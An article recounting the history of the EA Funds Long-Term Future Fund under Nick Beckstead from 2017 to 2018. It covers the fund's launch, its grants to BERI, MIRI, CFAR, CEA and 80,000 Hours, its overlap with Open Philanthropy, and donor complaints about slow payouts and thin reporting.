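# The EA Funds Long-Term Future Fund under Nick Beckstead, 2017–2018

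## How the fund was set up and what donors were told

The Long-Term Future Fund collected donations from individuals and granted them to people and organisations working on humanity's long-run prospects, above all on risks from advanced AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, launched it in February 2017 as one of four funds on its donation platform, EA Funds. Nick Beckstead managed it alone until August 2018. The fund no longer exists. EA Funds announced its replacement, a Transformative AI Fund, in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

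Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many early members gave to health charities in poor countries. Others adopted a view now called longtermism, which says that most people who will ever live will probably live in the far future, so even a small improvement in humanity's long-run prospects may outweigh large gains today. Longtermist donors look mainly for ways to reduce global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm, such as a severe pandemic or a disaster caused by advanced AI.

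Such donors had little to guide them. Charity evaluators covered only global development and animal welfare, according to Giving What We Can's *Introducing Effective Altruism Funds* (2017), a post for people who had pledged a tenth of their income through that CEA-run scheme. One way around this is a pooled fund, in which donors combine their money and someone who already follows the field chooses the grants.

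### Three weeks from concept to launch

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was then taking part in Y Combinator, a Californian programme that advises and invests in startups. CEA had decided to spend the quarter on fundraising infrastructure, partly because the founders and partners there were good at advising on money. *CEA update, February 2017* told supporters that the test would count as a success if feedback was positive and the funds raised more than $1 million in the quarter.

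William MacAskill, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), proposed the funds to the effective altruism movement on 8 February in CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017). Elie Hassenfeld of the charity evaluator GiveWell would run a fund for global health. Lewis Bollard would run one for animal welfare. He worked at the Open Philanthropy Project (Open Phil, since renamed Coefficient Giving), a very large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. Beckstead would run two, one for the long-run future and one for building the movement, later called the EA Community Fund. The platform opened on 28 February for a three-month trial. Kerry Vaughan, who worked on it at CEA, wrote in *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017) that the team had followed Y Combinator's advice to launch while still slightly embarrassed, and that it perhaps should have taken longer because so much money was at stake.

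Beckstead was a program officer at Open Phil and a trustee of CEA. For several years he had also advised a large private donor through the EA Giving Group, a donor-advised fund, in which donors legally give their money away but still recommend where it goes. CEA modelled the new platform on the group but dropped its $5,000 minimum. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, cited the group's early grants to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute, Charity Entrepreneurship and Founders Pledge as a "strong track record". In the EA Forum discussion of the concept post, *Introducing the EA Funds*, one reader disagreed, arguing that the case for Beckstead looked speculative and rested on shared values and trust in his judgment. The public list of his past grants ranked recipients by size but gave no amounts. Donors could see from it that he had found organisations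 early, but not what those organisations had done with the money.

The fund had a broad remit to improve humanity's long-run prospects, chiefly by reducing global catastrophic risks. A later description on Manifund, a funding platform, gives a genetically engineered pathogen as an example of such a risk. The description also includes advocacy in universities, government and industry on behalf of future generations.

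### Where a donation went

A donor made one payment to CEA and chose how to split it among the four funds. CEA held the money until a manager recommended a grant and CEA's trustees approved it, then paid the recipient. Legally, the donor had given the money to CEA, and the manager only advised. CEA preferred this to a separate donor-advised fund for each cause because it saved fees. Vaughan warned donors that CEA might have to use its own discretion in cases nobody had planned for, such as a manager resigning or finishing a term with money still in the fund.

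The trustees' approval was a light check. Managers sent their recommendations to Vaughan and his colleague Tara Mac Aulay without discussing them beforehand. Vaughan expected the board to refuse a grant only if it fell outside the fund's stated goals or CEA's charitable mission. Managers judged whether a grant was a good one.

In the concept post, CEA said it would require some reporting from fund managers but did not want to burden them and had not decided how much to require. By the launch, Mac Aulay was promising every donor a quarterly update with the fund's total size and the details of any grants. Mac Aulay also promised to publish grant reports and keep a grant history on each fund's page, much as Open Phil did. CEA promised less about the timing of grants, and a manager who saw a reason to save the money for later could do so with some explanation.

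CEA also pledged to weaken the funds' ties to Open Phil. If the project continued past its trial, at most half of the managers would be Open Phil program officers, though Vaughan noted that those officers might still control more than half of the money. In April CEA repeated the aim but had no firm plan for reaching it.

### The case for giving

The first argument was specialisation. A donor who wants to give well has to decide which problem matters most, which approaches to it work, which charities carry them out best, and which of those charities have a funding gap that nobody else will fill. The first decision depends most on values, so Vaughan left it to the donor. The others require current knowledge of a field, which program officers spend their working days acquiring.

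Beckstead's job at Open Phil helped him most in identifying funding gaps, because he could see what the largest funder in the field was about to pay for. Open Phil also limited its share of any one organisation's budget so that grantees would not depend on it, and a fund with many small donors could supply the remainder. A commenter at the launch pointed out that if Open Phil lost faith in a charity, a fund run by Open Phil's own officer would presumably withdraw too, leaving the charity about as vulnerable as before. Giving What We Can told its members that it was not confident on this point and gave the argument less weight.

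Other grants did not suit Open Phil at all because they were very small, urgent, or might embarrass a large foundation. An Open Phil grant had to go through its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, and its president, Cari Tuna, which could take more effort than a small grant was worth. A participant in the discussion of *Introducing the EA Funds* added that an officer sometimes wanted to make a grant but had no time to win over doubtful colleagues, and that the EA Giving Group had been useful in such cases. Another participant answered that having to persuade colleagues also catches mistakes. Both are right, and which effect is larger depends on how good the officer's judgment is without review.

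### The "last dollar" and funging

CEA argued that donors would do well even if Beckstead found no such grant. This argument depends on "funging" (from "fungible"), which happens when one donor's gift leads another funder to give less to the same recipient.

Take an invented case. Open Phil plans to give a charity $1 million, and the fund then gives the same charity $100,000.

| | Fund gives | Open Phil gives | Charity receives | Open Phil keeps for later |
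|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fund | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Open Phil cuts its grant | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Open Phil does not cut | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | $0 |

If Open Phil cuts its grant by the $100,000 that donors gave, the charity is no better off, and the good the donors do is whatever Open Phil eventually does with the money it saved. If Open Phil does not cut its grant, the good they do is whatever the charity can do with $1.1 million that it could not have done with $1 million.

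Open Phil's "last dollar" is the least valuable grant it ever expects to make. Money freed for Open Phil should do at least that much good, since Open Phil would otherwise not spend it. If the last dollar is worth *L*, an extra dollar to the charity is worth *C*, and Open Phil cuts its grant by a fraction *f* of the fund's gift, then each donated dollar is worth *fL* + (1 − *f*)*C*. This equals *L* with a full cut and *C*, which might be higher or lower, with no cut. So *L* is a floor only if the manager finds something better or arranges for Open Phil to make the cut. Vaughan proposed that a manager with no better idea could give to existing Open Phil grantees, and Open Phil could reduce its own support to match.

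The floor was the value of Open Phil's last dollar, and Open Phil's own "very tentative, unstable guess" was that this dollar would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose version of the argument CEA relied on, agreed, and pointed to scientific research, policy work, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks as areas where a great deal of money could still be useful. The comparison was relevant to donors who would otherwise have bought malaria nets, but of little use to those who would otherwise have given directly to an AI safety group.

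The argument also left out how long Open Phil might take to spend its money. In April, CEA's *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* listed as a mistake not having made clear enough that Open Phil would probably spend its last dollar decades later, which adds a good deal of risk that a gift to a GiveWell charity does not carry. CEA then added the point to EA Funds' *Why donate to Effective Altruism Funds?*. Open Phil had around $10 billion available and had granted about $20 million in 2015 and $100 million in 2016. At the 2016 rate, the money would last a century even with no investment returns. In that time, Open Phil's values could drift away from those of the fund's donors, others could take the best opportunities, and money could become less able to improve lives as the world grew richer. The expected value might still be high, but a donor who accepted the floor was trusting Open Phil's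 judgment far into the future.

### Objections from February to April 2017

Larks, a commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked the central question the day the idea became public or soon after: "Under what circumstances will the money end up going somewhere different?" Larks saw the point of a fund run by someone independent, such as Shulman, but thought a fund run by Open Phil staff looked much like a gift to Open Phil earmarked for a cause. Vaughan quoted the question in the launch post and answered it with the arguments above.

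One commenter on *Introducing the EA Funds* wrote that Open Phil had spent less than its budget the year before, so a lack of money for its staff to allocate was not the bottleneck. Another wondered why Open Phil had not paid for the funds itself, given that it had more reason than any outsider to trust its own officers. CEA replied that even if donations only replaced money Open Phil would otherwise have given, this would be better than what many individuals did with their donations. It added that anyone who expected to do better than that, and who thought the managers would only displace Open Phil's money, should not use the funds in their current form.

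Another worry was how much funding depended on Beckstead. One commenter counted two or three main funders of effective altruist organisations and said he was responsible for all of them. CEA could expect much of its income over the next decade to depend on him, which gave it little incentive to look for strategies he had not thought of. CEA agreed that there was probably a limit to how much one person should control. It was unsure whether Beckstead had reached that limit, but thought he would if EA Funds grew large. It hoped to address this through a market of competing managers, with donors able to move their money between them.

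Beckstead's seat on CEA's board made this more awkward, because the board had to approve his recommendations. The conflict mostly affected his other fund, the EA Community Fund, because CEA could itself ask that fund for money. Asked in April what he and CEA would do about recusal, Vaughan offered disclosure but no recusal rule. He wrote in *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* that donors should assume Beckstead would unintentionally favour CEA, although in his own experience Beckstead was a careful and objective decision-maker. Vaughan was candid that people who could not share that trust probably should not give to the EA Community Fund, but this left donors to guard against the conflict themselves.

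A commenter argued in February that pooling donations could hurt small projects, because it raises the smallest grant worth a manager's time and because a few experts know fewer people than a crowd of donors does. CEA answered that donors of $10,000 or less had seldom funded new projects, because checking one takes too long, and that the best backers of new work had budgets in the hundreds of thousands or more. A reply under *Introducing the EA Funds* gave the counterexample of a network of local groups that had raised $65,000 for 2016 entirely from donors giving less than $15,000 each. By April, a fundraiser for projects said that donors were already gathering around the funds, and that a refusal now meant "there are no other donors to appeal to anymore". Vaughan shared the fear of a single point of failure but also saw a benefit in having fewer independent funders, since a bad project would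 be less likely to find one willing to pay. The dispute over whether the funds neglected new organisations resumed in 2018.

Benjamin Hoffman, who had worked at GiveWell, criticized how CEA marketed the funds in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (April 2017). He argued that CEA drew people in with evidence about global poverty, used its own standing to win their trust, and then passed their money to Beckstead, an Open Phil officer, to spend at his discretion. Hoffman liked Beckstead, thought him open to contrary arguments, and didn't object to people delegating their giving to him. But he wanted a direct case for Beckstead and for work on the far future, so that people could see the assumptions and dispute them. He also pointed out that in early April Giving What We Can had recommended the funds as "the highest impact option for donors", which nobody could have known.

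Hoffman was plainly right about the wording. Giving What We Can softened it to "most donors", and CEA acknowledged that it had endorsed a product still on trial without linking to the arguments for it. His wider charge is more debatable. Vaughan replied that the launch post and the fund's page set out Beckstead's record. Hoffman granted that both were clear, but he was concerned about newcomers who arrived through material about experiments and audits. A reader of the forum version of *Effective altruism is self-recommending* saw little difference between recommending charities and recommending a fund that picks them, since both ask the donor to defer. In practice, though, a donor can examine a named charity before giving, whereas donors to the fund learned of the grants afterwards and so depended on the reports CEA had promised.

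CEA decided in April to continue the funds past the trial. It described feedback as positive overall, then added a note that commenters disputed this. By then the four funds had raised $672,925, about two-thirds of the $1 million target, including $250,000 from one donor. The Long-Term Future Fund had received $118,342, with another $8,151 a month in recurring donations. Beckstead had made one grant from it, giving all $14,838 it held at the time to the new Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Roughly $103,000 had come in since.

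## Choosing what to fund: the two grant rounds and the overlap with Open Philanthropy

Beckstead chose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund only twice. In March 2017 he gave a small sum to an organisation that had barely started. In summer 2018 he divided about sixty times as much among four established organisations. He had already recommended larger grants to all four at Open Phil.

### The grant to BERI in March 2017

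The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was a new non-profit that helped researchers studying existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. It offered them administrative and technical support and consultations with experts. Because it was independent of any university, it could work with several research groups and act faster than a university. Its founder, Andrew Critch, asked Beckstead for $50,000.

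Beckstead gave his reasons in EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017). He thought the idea made sense, knew Critch, and believed Critch could carry it out. He also expected to know in a year or two how helpful BERI had been. He did little to check whether someone else would have paid. He saw himself as the natural first person to ask, and he trusted the other likely donors to make fairly wise use of any money his grant saved them.

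Beckstead gave BERI the $14,838 that the fund then held. The remaining $35,162 came from the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund. If the Long-Term Future Fund had been empty that month, these other pools could probably have covered the whole $50,000. In that case the grant was an example of funging, and the fund's donors did not increase the total BERI received. Beckstead wrote in *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* that the arrangement "illustrates complex issues of fungibility", which he planned to discuss later.

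Four months after Beckstead's grant, Open Phil gave BERI $403,890, as it reported in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017). The money was for BERI's work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. BERI had already helped the group with web development and events, and could now hire contractors and part-time staff for it. Beckstead's colleague Daniel Dewey investigated Open Phil's grant. Beckstead had backed BERI before the field's largest funder did, which is some evidence that he chose well, although colleagues can easily influence each other.

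### The four grants of August 2018

By the summer of 2018 the fund was much larger, partly because donors had given cryptocurrency. In July Beckstead allocated all of it, along with all the money in his EA Community Fund, and CEA paid the grants on 15 August. The amounts below come from EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018).

| Recipient | Long-Term Future Fund | Share of that fund's round | EA Community Fund |
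|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 | 53% | – |
| CFAR | $174,021 | 19% | – |
| CEA | $162,537 | 18% | $56,061 |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | 10% | $75,818 |
| Founders Pledge | – | – | $393,939 |
| Total | $917,002 | 100% | $525,818 |

The $917,002 was more than 98% of the $931,840 that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out under Beckstead, so any assessment of his choices depends mostly on this one decision.

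The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does research in mathematics and computer science that it hopes will reduce the risks from advanced AI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops that teach adults techniques for thinking more clearly. Its link to the long-run future was less direct. In *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*, Open Phil said it hoped the workshops would lead talented people into more useful careers, and said that CFAR particularly wanted more people to work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours gives free career advice to talented young people who want to do good through their work.

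CEA's share was for a new project, later called Forethought, to expand university research into which problems most deserve attention, known as global priorities research. The project was to concentrate on longtermist questions.

Beckstead treated the two funds' grants as a single recommendation. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to each organisation's number of staff, then adjusted them in MIRI's favour because donors had shown more interest in the Long-Term Future Fund than in the EA Community Fund. Headcount is a reasonable guide if the money is meant to free up employees' time, since an organisation with twice the staff can usefully buy about twice as much childcare, but it doesn't reflect differences in the value of their work. Beckstead published no staff numbers, so donors could not work out how large the adjustment was.

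Many readers criticised the grants on the EA Forum, in the comments on Evan Gaensbauer's *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018). Gaensbauer had written the post in July, before the details of the grants were public. He now worried that giving CEA and 80,000 Hours money from both funds blurred the difference between the funds, and that organisations might conclude that movement-building projects needed a longtermist element to win Beckstead's support. Beckstead said that several recipients worked both on the movement and on the long-run future, and so met either fund's criteria.

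Another commenter noted that Beckstead, who chose the grants, was close to one recipient, presumably CEA, where he was a trustee. The commenter did not doubt his integrity but thought good governance required a much fuller explanation.

### Paying for employees' time

Beckstead suggested that recipients spend the money on saving their employees' time or making them more productive, for example by subsidising childcare or better electronics. He thought that a lack of money held back their work much less than it used to, and that such spending would better reflect the value of staff time and make employees more satisfied. Recipients could instead raise salaries or use the money for anything else they thought better.

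MIRI (2018) told its supporters that its grant was mainly for organisational efficiency and staff productivity. In the same post it announced a $1.02 million gift from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor in Canada. MIRI was in the middle of its largest hiring effort and described its finances as solid, which fits Beckstead's view that money was no longer the main obstacle.

Buying researchers' time can be worthwhile even when an organisation has money in the bank. If an extra hour of a researcher's work is worth $100 to a donor, and $30 of childcare frees an hour, the childcare is a good purchase. But the organisation could already have bought it, so the grant helps only if managers had been too frugal and the gift, or Beckstead's suggestion, changed their minds.

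An anonymous critic, whose comment Gaensbauer posted, wondered whether the published reasons were "a joke or a calculated insult". The critic took the talk of childcare and electronics as a sign that the area already had all the money it could use. Gaensbauer disagreed about the spending, writing that employees of small non-profits give up other careers and that the organisations need to keep experienced people as their knowledge grows. He called it "another question entirely" whether higher pay at established organisations was a better use of the money than starting new ones.

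Another commenter thought it very unlikely that organisations that Beckstead himself thought were not short of money would make better use of an extra dollar than a new one would. Beckstead had said he lacked the time to vet small new projects properly, and that bad ones could do harm. Those reasons explain why he did not fund new projects himself, but they don't show that the established organisations were the better use of $917,002.

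### The exclusion of universities

Beckstead did not consider anyone based at a university, because he believed university regulations made it hard to spend money on saving time. A philosopher of science objected on the Forum that academics can use grants to buy better equipment or to pay someone else to do their teaching. Some European Research Council grants pay for replacement teaching. The philosopher said excluding academics for this reason would be worrying in medicine or physics, and suspected the movement of favouring its own members over academics.

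The head of operations at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, supported Beckstead. Oxford could not pay directly for an employee's childcare, and its standard pay scale prevented it from raising the employee's salary to cover the cost. The head of operations disclosed that Open Phil was the institute's largest donor and that Beckstead had made the decision to fund it.

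That grant is also evidence that Beckstead had no general prejudice against universities. In February 2018, months before he excluded them, he was the investigator for five years of support to the institute. Open Phil's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* (2018) puts the total at about $3.1 million, including a later supplement.

The philosopher replied, correctly, that none of this dealt with teaching or equipment. Beckstead's reason holds for childcare and salaries but not for research time in general. An outside organisation can also get around the regulations by hiring help for academics. Open Phil had funded BERI partly because universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on support services. Beckstead could have bought time for university researchers through BERI, which received his first grant.

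### The same recipients at Open Phil

One commenter looked through Open Phil's grants and found $3.75 million to MIRI and $2.7 million to CEA, both with Beckstead as investigator. The commenter wrote that these were good grants, but that they meant Beckstead controlled two sources of money for the same causes. The commenter added that the funds he ran at CEA, the smaller source, "aren't really needed".

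Both figures are correct, and the overlap went further than these two grants.

| Recipient | Long-Term Future Fund, August 2018 | Open Phil general support, March 2017 to mid-2018 | Investigator at Open Phil |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 | $3,750,000 over three years (October 2017) | Beckstead |
| CEA | $162,537 | $2,500,000 (March 2017) and $2,688,000 (June 2018) | Beckstead |
| CFAR | $174,021 | $1,000,000 over two years (January 2018) | Beckstead |
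| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | $1,125,000 (March 2017) and $510,000 (2018) | Beckstead, with Nicole Ross in 2018 |

Open Phil's grants in the table total about $11.6 million, more than twelve times what the same four organisations received from the fund. The commenter's $2.7 million was the 2018 grant to CEA, which Open Phil made as £2 million. The grant's date comes from *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2018)*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Phil's money.

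Beckstead relied on this overlap when he explained the 2018 round. In the payout report, he wrote one paragraph of general reasons and four short comments, and linked to Open Phil's write-ups for his opinion of each organisation. The anonymous critic thought someone who knew only the best-known names in the movement could have written it in three minutes. That criticism is fair if the report is judged alone, but less fair if the linked write-ups are included.

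Those pages give substantive reasons for funding MIRI. Open Phil had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. A machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding then gave Open Phil a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* says that Open Phil's advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical, but that it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A donor who followed the link would have learned that the fund's largest grant was a long shot and why Beckstead might make it anyway.

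The CEA grant is harder to follow. Open Phil (2017) praised CEA's record of helping the movement grow but had reservations about its past management and marketing, and about the value of its research. The fund's money was for a new CEA research project, so the linked case for CEA was mainly about other activities. Beckstead gave donors only one sentence about the project itself.

### Whether the fund added anything

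In a statement that CEA (2018) published in August, Beckstead said he had wanted to make larger grants at Open Phil for effective altruism and global catastrophic risks but had not been able to. This was a large part of why he chose these recipients. He was in effect using the fund to top up organisations he already supported.

He did not say what had prevented larger grants, but Open Phil's limits on its funding are a likely cause. It aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget and less than half of CEA's. For 80,000 Hours, it had promised the smallest of three amounts, which turned out to be the sum that 80,000 Hours had raised from other donors in 2017. If limits like these were the obstacle, Open Phil would not have given the extra money itself, so the fund's grants did increase what the four organisations received, though the increase would last only if Open Phil did not give less the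 next time.

A grant may not increase what an organisation spends. When Open Phil first funded CEA, it expected to give $5 million in total if it renewed its support at the same level. It expected about $3.1 million of this to raise CEA's budgets for 2017 and 2018, and the rest partly to make up for lower fundraising from other donors and partly to go into reserves. The fund's much smaller grants could have had the same effect, especially at organisations that were no longer short of money.

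The purpose of the grants did not require a separate fund either. Open Phil had already expected CEA to use part of its 2017 grant to raise salaries that it considered too low, and Open Phil (2017) described a similar plan at 80,000 Hours. An organisation with general support from Open Phil could spend it on childcare or laptops, so the fund's contribution was to increase the total funding.

Critics wanted more than this, because CEA had promoted the fund on the basis of Beckstead's ability to find opportunities. Gaensbauer wrote that the recipients were the charities that donors "could and would have guessed". He thought the money would probably have gone to much the same places sooner without the fund. Another commenter thought, as Larks had in 2017, that giving to the fund was much like giving to Open Phil, and added that the best individual donors should be able to do better.

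CEA partly conceded the point. It had assumed that managers would easily find grants that were as good as those they made at work but that their employers were reluctant to fund, and this "turned out not to be the case in all situations". It still recommended the funds to people who wanted to save time, but now said that donors more involved in the movement might well do better choosing for themselves, especially if they knew of a promising early-stage project.

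The critics were right about the selection, since anyone could have read Open Phil's public list of grants and given to the same four organisations. Beckstead's advantage was knowing how far Open Phil's grants fell short of what he thought the organisations should have. He could have told donors the size of each gap and why Open Phil had not filled it, but the payout report includes neither.

### Bollard's first round

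Lewis Bollard, who ran the Animal Welfare Fund, also worked at Open Phil. In his first round, in April 2017, he gave $180,000 to nine groups and wrote a separate explanation for each in *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*.

Several of these explanations concerned what Open Phil could not do. It already provided roughly half the budgets of The Humane League, Compassion in World Farming USA and Brazil's Fórum Nacional, and Bollard worried that more funding from Open Phil would make them too dependent on it. He gave the three groups a total of $60,000, a third of the round. Bollard also gave extra money to Open Phil's grantees, but he told donors why each needed money from another source.

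Bollard used the rest to fill other kinds of funding gaps. The Effective Altruism Foundation received $30,000 to continue its research on wild animal welfare, which had lost its funding after internal changes. New Harvest, which supports research on growing meat from cells, received $30,000 because Bollard expected big donors to cover the needs of a similar group, the Good Food Institute. He kept some grants small because he thought Open Phil might take over the funding later, and he passed over Mercy for Animals because he was confident that major donors would fund it.

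The size of the funds explains part of the contrast in 2017, since $14,838 is too little to do much for nine groups. Size was no longer a reason in 2018, when Beckstead had five times as much as Bollard had spent in his first round and chose four recipients.

A commenter on the Forum guessed that Beckstead could usually persuade Open Phil to make the grants he wanted, whereas Bollard often had good ideas left over and so had more use for a second source of money. Beckstead's July 2018 reply to Gaensbauer supports the guess about him. He wrote that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Phil, and that he had come across fewer new organisations he wanted to support than he had expected. If this explanation is right, his success at Open Phil left him little to do for the fund's donors except enlarge grants he had already made.

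## Paying out and reporting: the delays, the complaints and the replies

After paying BERI in March 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund made no grants for 17 months, until 15 August 2018, while donors kept giving. CEA had promised donors quarterly updates, but acknowledges in *Mistakes we've made* that it did not always provide regular ones.

### A growing balance

The published figures for the fund's balance do not all measure the same thing.

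| Date | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $14,838 | Everything the fund held, all paid to BERI |
| April 2017 | About $103,000 | Donations since the BERI grant |
| January 2018 | $348,167 | Unspent money listed on the EA Funds website |
| End of March 2018 | Over $1 million | Unspent money, including gifts CEA had not yet received |
| August 2018 | $917,002 | Everything the fund held, all paid out |

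The January figure comes from Henry Stanley's *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* (2018), a post by a donor who had copied the balances from the website. The Long-Term Future Fund still had 95% of the money it had ever received. The EA Community Fund had 71%, the global development fund 49%, and the Animal Welfare Fund, which was about to make more grants, 18%.

Stanley published a second post on 4 April with the same balances, to the dollar, so the post is not evidence of what the fund held that month. In July Evan Gaensbauer compared those balances with the $1 million and concluded that Beckstead's two funds had grown by nearly 200% in several months, but the real growth was smaller and had taken longer.

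The $1 million was also too high. CEA's *EA Funds* (2018), an update from that August, explained that the March balances included money CEA expected but had not yet received. Some of it never came, because several people had entered large donations in December only to test the platform. The Animal Welfare Fund had the largest discrepancy, with more than $500,000 of expected money in its March balance. When Beckstead emptied his two funds, a commenter noticed that the payouts were 10–15% below the March figures, even though donors had presumably given more since.

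Even so, the fund paid out more than two and a half times the balance Stanley had found in January. Much of the increase probably came from cryptocurrency, which had risen sharply in price in late 2017. EA Funds began accepting it during that boom, and CEA made it easier for people with large gains to donate them tax-efficiently. Beckstead told Gaensbauer in July that an influx of these donations had made paying out the funds a higher priority, but he gave no amounts. Some of the money may already have been there in January, since the balances on the website were often out of date.

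### Stanley's complaints and remedies

Stanley thought EA Funds was an excellent idea and had encouraged others to donate. When he asked CEA in January why so much money was unspent, it replied that managers had a lot of discretion and tended to make large grants infrequently. It said it might reconsider this.

Beckstead did not comment on Stanley's January post, but Elie Hassenfeld, who ran the global development fund, did. Hassenfeld said he planned to consider grants whenever GiveWell allocated its own discretionary money, normally four times a year. He also asked donors whether they wanted him to keep about $500,000 in reserve for unusual opportunities. In April he paid out $1.5 million.

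In his April post, Stanley complained that the funds paid out too rarely and kept their money in cash, where it earned no interest. He also objected that they published no schedule, so donors could not make an informed choice between giving to a fund and giving directly to a charity. His last complaint, which he considered weaker, was that the intentions of donors and managers could diverge before the money was paid out. For example, someone might give to the Animal Welfare Fund to support vegan advocacy and find two years later that the manager had become more interested in wild animals.

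He proposed that the funds pay out regularly, perhaps every three months, and put idle money into low-risk investments such as government bonds. He also wanted CEA to publish the managers' plans and be realistic about how much time they had. If a manager was too busy, the fund could do as Giving What We Can did and give regularly to a standing list of charities until the manager changed it. This would have suited Beckstead's fund well, since it would probably have led to grants similar to those he eventually made, only sooner.

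Marek Duda, who was responsible for EA Funds at CEA, replied that many of the points seemed valid. CEA was working on a display of up-to-date balances and looking for alternatives to cash, and he expected to publish details within a couple of weeks. CEA published nothing more until August, after Gaensbauer had also complained, and later listed this delay among its mistakes.

CEA argued against a fixed schedule in its August update, saying that managers should give when they see good opportunities because a good grant made later is likely to be better than a rushed one. That is a fair argument for a manager waiting for a better opportunity, but Beckstead had given priority to his work at Open Phil.

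### What the delay cost

To estimate the cost of waiting, Stanley used a figure from 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), a survey of people at 17 organisations. Most of the organisations were in the effective altruism movement, and they included all four that Beckstead funded in 2018. Respondents said how much more they valued a donation now than the same donation a year later. The average, weighted by organisation size, was 12%, so $100 now was worth as much to them as $112 a year later.

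At that rate, $348,167 paid immediately is worth as much to the recipients as $389,947 paid a year later. If the fund holds the money in cash for the year and then pays out $348,167, the recipients are about $41,800 worse off.

The lost interest was much smaller. Three-month US government bonds paid about 1.7% a year when Stanley wrote, or about $5,900 on the same balance. The $41,800 already includes this, because a fund that earned the interest could pass it on. Even then, the recipients would have been about $35,900 worse off, so paying out sooner mattered far more than investing the cash.

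The result depends heavily on the discount rate, and the answers to the survey varied widely.

| Discount rate | Place in the survey | Cost of holding $348,167 for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Lowest answer | $10,400 |
| 12% | Average weighted by size | $41,800 |
| 14% | Median | $48,700 |
| 44% | Highest answer | $153,200 |

Stanley himself found 12% surprisingly high, given how much money Open Phil and Good Ventures had for these organisations. Other answers in the survey support his doubt. On a scale from 0 to 4, the organisations gave an average rating of 1.2 for how much a lack of money held them back, compared with 2.5 for a lack of talented people. 80,000 Hours also warned that many respondents had probably answered difficult questions quickly, and that one person at a large organisation could greatly affect a weighted average.

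Beckstead said in the EA Funds payout report that the 2018 recipients were much less short of money than before, which also suggests a lower rate. If 3–6% a year is closer to the truth for them, holding the January balance for a year cost between $10,000 and $21,000. By August the balance was larger, and each further month would have cost about $2,300 at 3% or $9,200 at 12%.

A low rate makes the delay look less serious, but it also weakens the case for the grants, since an organisation that loses little by waiting for money probably does not need it badly. The highest rates in the survey came from early-stage projects that could run out of money. By then, Beckstead had stopped considering most requests from such projects.

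It was less clear whether CEA should at least have invested the cash. One commenter on CEA's August update expected a year in government bonds to gain only about 1% after costs, and thought setting up the investments could take several months of someone's time. Another estimated that $2 million could earn $40,000 to $140,000 a year for about a week of work, though the higher figure was based on stock-market returns, which carry a risk of losses. CEA had looked briefly at the options and wanted to invest eventually, but did not want to complicate its accounts yet.

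### Beckstead's update of April 2018

Beckstead published an update in April because the funds had grown and people were worried about how seldom he made grants or reported on them. He was a few months behind a schedule that he had never made public. He planned to recommend grants that would use up all the money by 1 July. He missed that deadline but made the recommendations later in July.

After that, he expected to make grants about once a year. Each time he would either spend most of the money or tell donors he had decided to hold it. He did not yet know when in 2019 the next round would be. He did not want to make grants more often because Open Phil paid for most of the other grants he recommended, and each round at EA Funds took significant attention. Annual grants were much less frequent than the quarterly ones Stanley had asked for, but donors could now decide whether they were willing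 to wait. They could have decided this a year earlier if Beckstead had published his original schedule.

Beckstead expected to give mostly to organisations he knew and had supported before, although he might fund a new initiative that did not suit Open Phil. He would not review unsolicited proposals for small new projects, such as a year or two of work by one or two people, because he lacked the time to vet them. He rarely gave any unsolicited proposal much thought unless someone he trusted strongly recommended it.

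Beckstead worried less about wasted money than about three other risks from badly vetted projects. A project could represent important ideas poorly, which might put people off them. It could fail but carry on for too long, keeping a better project from taking its place. It could also do other harm, which he did not specify. The first two risks are plausible in a small movement, where one weak organisation may be the only one working on its subject. They are good reasons to vet projects carefully, but they do not explain why nobody else could do the vetting.

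A commenter under Gaensbauer's post suggested paying people to make such judgments, and added that someone without time to make them should not be in charge of the fund. The commenter thought the idea that a small new organisation would do net harm "smacks of hubris".

Recommendations from trusted people save a fund manager time, but Beckstead's reliance on them also made it harder for applicants without connections to get grants. A commenter on Stanley's April post said this was a problem across the movement, and that promising people struggled to raise even modest sums if funders did not know them. Another replied that personal recommendations work very well, and that Y Combinator finds most of its best companies through them.

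For small projects, Beckstead recommended EA Grants, a separate CEA programme that was meant to have more time for vetting. Its website listed applications as closed and gave no date for the next round. CEA has since admitted that several times in 2018 it announced when a round would open and then did not open it, which misled people about whether they needed to find other funding. As a CEA trustee, Beckstead could have checked before he sent applicants there. In July he also suggested BERI, which had invited proposals in June.

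### Newer or established organisations

Gaensbauer was not a donor to EA Funds but had followed it closely. In April JP Addison, who worked at CEA, told him by email to expect plans for more grants and better reporting before July. Gaensbauer published his complaint on the EA Forum in late July, when CEA had still announced nothing.

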